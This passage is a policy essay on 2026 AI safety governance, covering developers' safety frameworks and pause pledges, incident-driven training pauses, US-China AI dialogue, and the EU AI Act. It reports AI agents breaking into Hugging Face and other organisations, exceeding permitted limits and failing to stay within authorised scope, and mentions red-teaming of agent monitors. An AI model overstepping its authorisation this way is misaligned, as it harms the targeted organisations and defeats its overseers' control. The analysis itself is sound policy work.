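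The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is less favourable. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any subject was a B+, for information sharing. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems that could threaten humanity, and six of the nine failed it.

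The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its graders share those concerns. Mistral, a French company whose models anyone can download, told Axios that the approach penalises open models. The grades depend heavily on the graders' standards, but the factual findings less so. One such finding is that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no published framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments.

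### When rivals become a reason to relax

Several developers now judge their own risks partly by comparison with other companies. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model, its 2025 framework lets it cite how little risk the model adds to what competitors already offer. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

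There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If criminals can already use one company's model to plan an attack, a second company protects few people by withholding a similar one. But if six companies in turn each release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, the last is 77% riskier than the model they started from, even though each company can correctly call its own contribution small. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

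Anthropic went further in its first policy, from September 2023, which required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company removed that requirement in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

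Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, since overall risk depends on what every frontier developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

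Anthropic still makes some conditional commitments to delay development. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay further development until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay as long as necessary to match their precautions. It makes no firm promise to delay if a careless rival is level with it, the situation *Racing to the Precipice* identifies as most dangerous.

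In Granovetter's model, Anthropic's pledge had a threshold of zero before the revision, since it applied whatever other companies did. The condition about competitors now has the highest possible threshold, because every one of them must qualify. If all developers adopt that condition, they can keep a common standard once they have it, but nobody will take the first step towards it. Only the commitment to delay when it is in the lead still allows Anthropic to move first.

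Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically given up hard commitments and will rely on arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He credits the company with honesty, because he thinks openly abandoning a promise is better than quietly breaking it later. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But a commenter on that post recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment.

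Both accounts can be true, because the text allowed revision while employees encouraged people to treat it as binding. Anthropic's reasoning is sound up to a point, since one player's restraint in a repeated game achieves little if the others never return it. But the company changed its policy before any rival forced it to choose, so nobody found out whether a pause would have led others to pause. The next company to make an unconditional pledge will also find it harder to convince people.

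By July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. In December, METR had listed these four among eight companies with conditions for stopping development. Stelling and colleagues do not include any of the other four (Magic, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA) among the five leading developers, so the pledge to stop survives in its original form mainly at companies that are less likely to need it.

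### How a threshold moves

Anthropic revised its policy four more times by 8 July, and some of the changes tightened it. In April, the company said it would strongly consider a pause even in cases its conditional commitments don't cover. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers for its risk reports.

The threshold for automated AI research, which in February was two years of progress in one year, was harder to settle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, so the company won't treat it as crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. AI could therefore be doing much of the research without triggering the safeguards if something else, such as a chip shortage,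 is holding progress back.

The wording matters because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed by October. Anthropic's policy also uses a doubling as its threshold, but it refers to capabilities as a whole and uses a different baseline. Whether the company has crossed that threshold therefore depends largely on its own judgement. Better definitions of a new concept are welcome, but if a developer revises a definition just as its models approach the threshold, outsiders have trouble telling whether the new definition is better or just more convenient.

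### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

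On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and an Axios report from August, it also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began offering Astra to selected customers.

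On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing frontier AI development and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators a place inside the company. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that AI companies did not need to slow down together. But he also said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

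On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs again exceeded its permitted limits. OpenAI stopped the run and by the 25th had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported (in a story carried by Reuters) that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

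Evidence from the autumn only partly shows what lasted. OpenAI's agents were completing research tasks inside the company in October, but the published success rates don't show whether any of the paused models were doing the work. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to the access that Amodei had promised, but in November such access still depended on company policy.

### Norm, liability or self-protection?

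A shared norm is one possible explanation for the pauses. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In August, OpenAI stopped work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, which fits that rule, written more than a year earlier. The September pledges also look like the reciprocity a norm needs, since one company acted first and its closest rival promised to match it.

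Fear of liability would explain much of the same conduct. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits and investigations. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was already examining several developers, and a senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in September. California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaches its own framework, which gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks but also to promise less in them.

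The developers may also have acted as any firm would after losing control of a dangerous process. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused the kinds of work in which something had gone wrong. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra even if no other company would have objected to its release.

These explanations lead to different expectations in other situations.

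| Situation | Shared norm | Fear of liability | Own risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival has an incident | Developers without one also hold back | They hold back if a court could blame them for the same fault | They hold back only if they find the same weakness |
| One developer carries on regardless | Others criticise it, and it gives reasons | Others have little reason to comment | Others have little reason to comment |
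| The harm stays inside the company | The developer pauses and tells the others | It has little reason to tell anyone | It pauses but need not tell anyone |
| Work can resume | When safeguards meet a standard the others accept | When the legal exposure is acceptable | When the developer thinks it has fixed the fault |

A pause by a developer that didn't have an accident is better evidence of a shared norm than a pause by the company that did. Suppose, using invented percentages, that the company's own risk management makes it 80% likely to pause, and that a norm would raise this to 90%. Its pause then multiplies the odds that a norm exists by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If a developer without an accident has a 5% chance of pausing for its own reasons and a 50% chance under a norm, its pause multiplies the odds by ten.

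That evidence is thin. METR dates its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September, which was the day Anthropic launched the model and two days after OpenAI's latest incident. Meta's delay is better evidence of restraint by an uninvolved company, but Zuckerberg didn't present it as an obligation for the whole industry. Anthropic's disclosure in July came after OpenAI's agents had made news. Anthropic may have checked its own records because it thought it should, or because it expected someone else to find the breaches. Dated internal messages about who proposed the search and why could help distinguish these motives, and investigators may eventually obtain them.

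Anthropic's justification of its February revision is better evidence for a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink treat it as a sign of a norm when actors feel they have to explain departing from it, and Anthropic explained its departure at length. Stelling and colleagues found no such justification when xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their frameworks in 2025. At least one leading developer acted as if it owed others an explanation for departing from the pledge, while two others apparently didn't.

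The pauses therefore look like risk management under legal pressure, with some influence from earlier promises. The evidence for a norm would be stronger if a developer with no incident of its own held back a product that customers wanted and a rival was already selling.

### Applying the maturity test

*Mutual recognition* exists in only part of the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic matched each other's pledge within days, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. METR has repeatedly tested both companies' models in partnership with them, but it tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without those companies' involvement. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral objects to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else", in effect denying that the largest developers are entitled to write the rules.

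Developers come closest to meeting the *agreed content* criterion on the duties to test models, protect their weights and add safeguards before release. They don't agree on how much risk is acceptable. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check, so a developer may be unable to tell when a rival has broken the rule.

The evidence on *compliance when costly* is mixed. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned release, more than any developer was known to have given up before 2026. But it did so after its own incidents. No developer is known to have stopped only because a rule required it while a rival moved ahead. Anthropic had promised to do so, but withdrew the promise before it faced that choice.

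*Durability* also varies. Companies have kept publishing and updating frameworks, and testing before release has survived several generations of models, but Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause lasted 29 months. GPT-4 was the leading model when Anthropic made the pledge, and Claude Opus 4.6 was released in the month Anthropic withdrew it. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 180 times as long as for GPT-4. The industry adopted this promise faster than states usually adopt treaties, but Anthropic, its main author, withdrew it before it could apply to the systems it was written for.

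The developers' *ability to bind themselves* is the weakest point. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's safety decisions, but managers can act without the company's internal safety advisory group. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any body at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, a trust that receives its risk reports and an annual outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. It also let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking its systems for monitoring AI agents, and METR reports that the researcher found several new weaknesses. But under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the scaling policy, and the trust only has to be consulted. The board was therefore best placed to hold the company to its pause pledge but could also release the company from it.

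## How mature are the norms between states?

Anthropic's board could release the company from its pledge to pause because no law required the company to keep it. A government can bind the companies in its own territory, but not a rival's companies. A rule that reaches every frontier developer therefore needs agreement between states, above all between the United States and China. States have signed many texts on AI since 2023, but almost none has yet required a signatory to give anything up.

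### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no specific duties, but the United States and China had never before endorsed the same description of the danger. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

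| Summit | Main text for governments | Major AI powers that stayed out | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU | None | Catastrophic risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | China | Thresholds for severe risk, with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement by about 60 signatories | United States, Britain | Access, investment, energy use |
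| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration by more than 80 countries | None | Development and shared benefits |

In Seoul, where companies made their own safety commitments, governments promised to work out when a model's risks become severe. They adopted no such thresholds in Paris. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain refused partly because it found the text too weak on national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

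Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that within two years Britain and the United States both renamed the safety institutes that came out of Bletchley. Britain's institute now has "security" in its name, and the American one has "standards and innovation". Chesterman also recalls that many people who attended the Paris summit thought it resembled a trade show.

The first and last of the four texts are the only ones that both the United States and China have signed. The first describes a danger, and the last mostly describes benefits and how to share them, so the long list of signatures from New Delhi is poor evidence that states still agree about the danger. India had a fair reason to change the subject, because most countries have no frontier developer to test and their governments worry more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Starting with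 wide participation and weak obligations can also work. Chesterman points out that human rights norms grew that way in the twentieth century, though they took decades.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. They write one summary report a year, which should inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers, which meets in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a developer, demand documents or order anyone to stop development.

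The United States opposed even this panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach. According to Chesterman, the panel first convened in July 2026. Before the autumn's diplomacy, Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, judged that no international institution had made substantial progress on governing AI. It added that the UN has too little money and technical staff to keep pace, and that it usually decides by consensus, which weakens texts to what the least willing member will accept.

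A panel without powers can still help rivals agree on facts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a common model for such proposals, began work in 1988 and published its first report in 1990. States signed a framework treaty in 1992 and agreed in 1997 on binding cuts, which the United States never ratified. If the AI panel moved at the same pace, states might agree on the facts within two years and on the first binding limits within nine, possibly without the United States, which hosts most of the leading developers.

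The UN's better claim is that it includes everyone. Chesterman cites its 2024 estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while at least a hundred had joined none. He also notes that in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that year, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

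### Human control of nuclear decisions

The clearest and narrowest agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, mentions the agreement in its account of the 2026 talks. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia, which inherited a partly automated Soviet system for ordering retaliation, was not a party to the 2024 statement.

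Neither government gave up much by making the promise, because neither appears to have wanted a machine to decide on a launch. The promise also covers only the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A rule of human control keeps somebody in Petrov's position, but it doesn't give that person time to think or a way to check a warning from an AI system that has been right a thousand times before.

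Still, the statement has some strengths. It is simple, and both governments reported it in similar words. The US Congress also wrote into a defence law that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This gives the United States a domestic commitment that will outlast the president who made the promise.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

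American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold another formal exchange until September 2026, when the two countries' trade negotiators were meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the second exchange candid, in-depth and constructive. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the two teams. It describes the meeting as the first AI dialogue, despite the earlier one in Geneva. In the 28 months between the two meetings, a time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 128-fold.

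Days later, on 25 September, Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington and the two agreed to go further. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House described much the same outcome but wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term, though Beijing's use of "AI" in its name for the dialogue suggests otherwise.

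Neither side had publicly defined "incident", and that definition matters more than the name. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, calls on the two governments to define a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events they must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one of them does not report. The commentary also calls for more countries to take part.

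Speed would be a problem even with good definitions. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably behind the break-in at Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the American government might have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing during that time. According to Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A hotline between governments depends on how fast developers detect their own accidents and report them to their government.

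The United States and China have made a modest promise to talk again about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported from the White House that the dialogue would meet by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and open a direct line for serious incidents. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month and proposed that it turn to what developers must do before they release a system. 聯合新聞網 gave the day as 27 November. There is no confirmed report that the meeting took place then or that the governments postponed it, so the promise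 cannot yet be counted as kept.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also reports his view that competition between the two countries would not affect this understanding.

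China's version of the understanding is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi speaks of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention armies. Centrum.cz likewise finds no limits on military systems in the foreign ministry's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. The only public evidence for it is an interview with one American minister.

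Even Bessent's version leaves the main terms undefined. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Suppose a general approves an air campaign on Monday and software then picks 400 targets by Friday. A human was involved in the decision to launch a major operation, but no human may have weighed any of the strikes individually.

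Trump gave mixed signals about what else he wanted. TVN24's Polish report *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* quotes him as saying that he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms. In Shenzhen he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. These positions can be consistent if the mechanisms are only talks and telephone lines.

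Neither side made concessions in the competition over chips. An American rule that took effect on the day the presidents met requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power there. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has made safety talks less likely. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed publicly over chip controls, and Guo says the Chinese don't know whom they can talk to. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

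### Where the law turns a pledge into a duty

Some governments have adopted binding rules within their own borders. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training material. The act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Providers of these models must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents.

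The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to political pressure because it isn't binding. The act itself is binding, though, so Meta still has to obey it.

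American states have passed narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Many other rules don't cover such models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Other state laws deal with particular uses of AI rather than powerful models. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

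On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it.

| Arrangement | Legal force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
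|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The act binds, the code doesn't | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Binding | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Binding from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | No legal deadline | None |
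| US-China incident channel | Political agreement | None published | None |

The accord improves on the developers' own norms by including companies that had stayed outside them. Meta had refused to sign the European code, and xAI had received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. The accord's content is also sensible, since it includes outside auditors and board committees, which Stelling and colleagues found missing from most frameworks. But if one company left, the others would have to decide whether to bear the cost of audits that a competitor avoids, and the government has given itself no power to intervene. Trump has meanwhile tried to stop US states from regulating AI, which would remove the binding rules and leave the voluntary accord.

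The binding laws also have gaps. The AI Act excludes systems built solely for military purposes, and its duties mainly attach to models that a provider places on the European market, whereas OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they entered Hugging Face. California counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so a similar break-in might not qualify on that ground. California also largely enforces what a company has promised in its own framework, while the EU sets a minimum that the company can't change.

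Timing is also a problem. The Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models, and legislators hurriedly added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The powers to enforce those rules took effect 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Over about the same period, rough figures suggest that the time horizon of the best systems rose from 30 seconds to a working week, several thousand times as long. According to The National Law Review, an amendment of July 2026 also postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

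### Could the two powers accept enforcement?

Chatham House argues that an enforceable international agreement is politically untenable for both leading powers at present. The United States hosts most of the large AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to accept foreign limits on them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Both governments also think advanced AI could give one of them an advantage the other could never match. Chatham House therefore expects durable governance to emerge only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating.

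Regulators have far less money than developers, which makes the problem worse. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Britain gave its new safety institute £100 million for two years, an amount these companies would invest in just over two hours. Regulators therefore rely on the developers for much of what they know about the models.

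The argument about China is strong against any treaty that depends on inspecting models, but it applies less to narrower rules. Two governments can promise to report accidents without opening their developers' files to each other, just as the nuclear powers first banned the tests that they could detect from a distance.

The argument about the United States has a larger gap. Washington can regulate OpenAI, but no American law protects the country from a model that a Chinese company builds carelessly. Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use against computer networks. That concern gives Washington an interest in rules that bind China, and China will want something in return. But Bessent's answer is that American companies must stay ahead, so Chatham House may well be right about what Washington will do, even if its explanation is incomplete.

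Chesterman discusses an alternative from Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Maas describes how earlier arms control began with groups of experts who shared an understanding of a new technology and presented limits on it as a global norm. Governments later built formal cooperation on that norm. He would let "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle the norms for AI first, even if this leaves several overlapping sets of rules.

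Small groups of governments already cooperate on AI norms. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and safety institutes from about ten governments have worked together since 2024 on how to test models. This cooperation is useful even if no other government joins, because a better test for dangerous abilities helps whoever uses it. A small group can also act while the UN is still debating.

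Chesterman objects that this takes time, and that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do without asking who has the power and the incentive to do it. Private companies make many of the most important decisions. Norms for frontier AI also need the support of critical states, but groups of like-minded governments tend to leave out the rival whose consent matters most. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the network of institutes. In Granovetter's model, the first adopters bring in others only if somebody's threshold for joining is low enough, and nothing suggests that China will accept limits on its developers because Canada and Japan have accepted limits on theirs.

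Chesterman agrees with Chatham House that major changes in world order have needed a crisis. The summer of 2026 offers a small test of this claim. Within eleven weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, though other causes, including the wider thaw in relations, may have mattered more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks that Trump's confidence in an American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, and that an AI arms control treaty remains very unlikely. This limited shock may have helped to produce the channel, but it didn't persuade either government to slow its own developers.

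### What smaller wars do to the rules

Wars in which great powers are not fighting each other may also weaken the agreements between them. These smaller wars let armies try new weapons and give other governments a reason to excuse allies that use them. Once a weapon is in ordinary use, a great power that has promised to limit it may see less reason to keep that promise.

Chesterman writes that many governments have quietly tolerated autonomous weapons in Ukraine because they sympathise with its defence against Russia. The pressure towards autonomy there is practical, because a drone that loses its radio link to jamming can still hit its target if software guides it over the last stretch. Chesterman also describes how one state can reuse an excuse made for others. Some international lawyers defended NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 as "illegal but legitimate", and Russia later used such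 arguments for its annexation of Crimea and its invasion of Ukraine.

Smaller wars don't always have this effect. Syria's government used chemical weapons in its civil war, but the great powers didn't start to treat them as normal. In 2013 the United States and Russia jointly made Syria declare its stockpile and hand it over, although attacks continued. The reaction of other states seems to matter more than the violation itself, since governments mostly condemned the chemical attacks but mostly excused the use of drones.

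The effect of the practice in Ukraine on the Shenzhen understanding may be hard to see, because the practice does not necessarily violate it. If a soldier chooses the target and the drone finds its own way there, a human has been involved. Armies can get used to giving humans a smaller and smaller role without breaking the wording of the rule.

Governments have had little success in fixing that part by agreement. They put autonomous weapons on the agenda of a UN weapons convention in 2014, and experts have met about them regularly since 2017. Chesterman observes that states that were more able to deploy such weapons were less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, about 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of voluntary principles, but the United States and China declined. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, their presidents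 agreed on a similar idea. Their understanding is private and unwritten, which makes it easier for both sides to accept than a public text, but also easier to reinterpret.

### How these norms do on the maturity test

States can agree on a norm in words, build an institution to support it, and follow it when that puts them at a disadvantage. Each step is harder than the one before, and norms that involve both the United States and China rarely get past the first step.

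| Norm | Agreed words | Institution | Compliance at a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control nuclear launch decisions | Yes, from both presidents in 2024 | None | Little to give up so far |
| Humans take part in major military operations | American account only; China's is broader | None | Untested between them; smaller wars push the other way |
| Governments warn each other of AI incidents | Yes, but "incident" is undefined | A channel, with no published procedures | No publicly known use |
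| Developers test models before release | General support | National institutes, none shared by the two powers | Companies bear costs under EU and state law; neither power has held back its developers for the other's sake |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Non-binding resolutions | A group of experts | The most capable states resist |

The United States and China recognise each other, but only to a limited extent. Their presidents met three times in 2026, and each country accepts the other as a party to talks about AI. In Wendt's terms, that makes them rivals rather than enemies. But American chip controls rest on the view that Chinese progress in AI is itself a danger, which is hard to reconcile with accepting China as a legitimate builder of frontier systems. The two countries also support different forums. The United States voted against the UN panel, while China backs the UN and in 2025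 proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation.

The nuclear statement does best on agreed content because almost anyone could recognise a plain violation. The terms "major", "incident" and "human involvement" are vague enough that each government can decide for itself that it has complied. The EU's code comes closest to a definition that two parties could apply in the same way, since it sorts incidents by the harm they cause and sets a deadline for each kind.

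The United States and China have hardly been tested on whether they will follow AI norms when doing so harms their own interests. Such a test could come without warning. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese ministry, a prompt report might reveal what the agent had seen and how it got in. An intelligence agency would want to keep that secret, and it might have days to persuade the president to say nothing. The channel for reporting such incidents will remain unproven until a government uses it despite such advice.

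Norms between states have a short and uneven record of lasting. Neither government has so far withdrawn the nuclear statement, despite a change of American president. The Geneva talks did not survive that change, and the new administration declined to enforce a January 2025 American rule that controlled the export of some model weights. The summit series has continued, mainly because it changed its subject.

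The EU can bind itself better than the United States or China can. A Commission that wants to relax the AI Act must get an amendment through the European Parliament and the member governments in public view, as it did in 2026. But few frontier developers are European. In the United States, courts and Congress could hold a president to an agreement, but the administration has preferred accords and understandings that they cannot enforce. China has no independent domestic body that could hold its government to an agreement, although the government can compel its developers to obey.

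The understandings of 2026 depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. In Shenzhen, CNA reports, Trump told Xi that their countries would get along while the two of them were in charge. Trump had just lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, and his term ends in January 2029.

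## Can norms be made to form faster, or capabilities to grow more slowly?

The understandings between Trump and Xi may have little more than two years to become firmer before Trump leaves office. Most binding rules on earlier technologies took much longer to form. Advocates can try to close this gap by getting rivals to agree sooner or by slowing AI development to allow more time for agreement, and many want to do both.

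### Promises made before the capability exists

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated step if a stated capability or event occurs. Rivals may accept one more easily before any of them has the capability, because the promise doesn't yet require them to do anything and nobody knows who will have to keep it first.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a pausing scheme for the whole industry. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model has them, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They resume once they have analysed the capability and their safeguards meet an agreed level. The scheme could start as a voluntary practice and later be implemented through a contract, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Because its rivals pause too, the developer that reports the danger doesn't hand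 them the lead. The risk of doing so was Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause.

A little evidence suggests that advance promises affect conduct. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 matched a rule it had written more than a year earlier.

A promise of this kind fails if the tests can no longer show whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose developers agree to pause when a model can do 40-hour tasks, but the hardest tasks in their test take 16 hours. A model with a 20-hour time horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon may both score near the top, even though only the second should trigger the pause. A developer that would rather not pause also has a reason to test less thoroughly.

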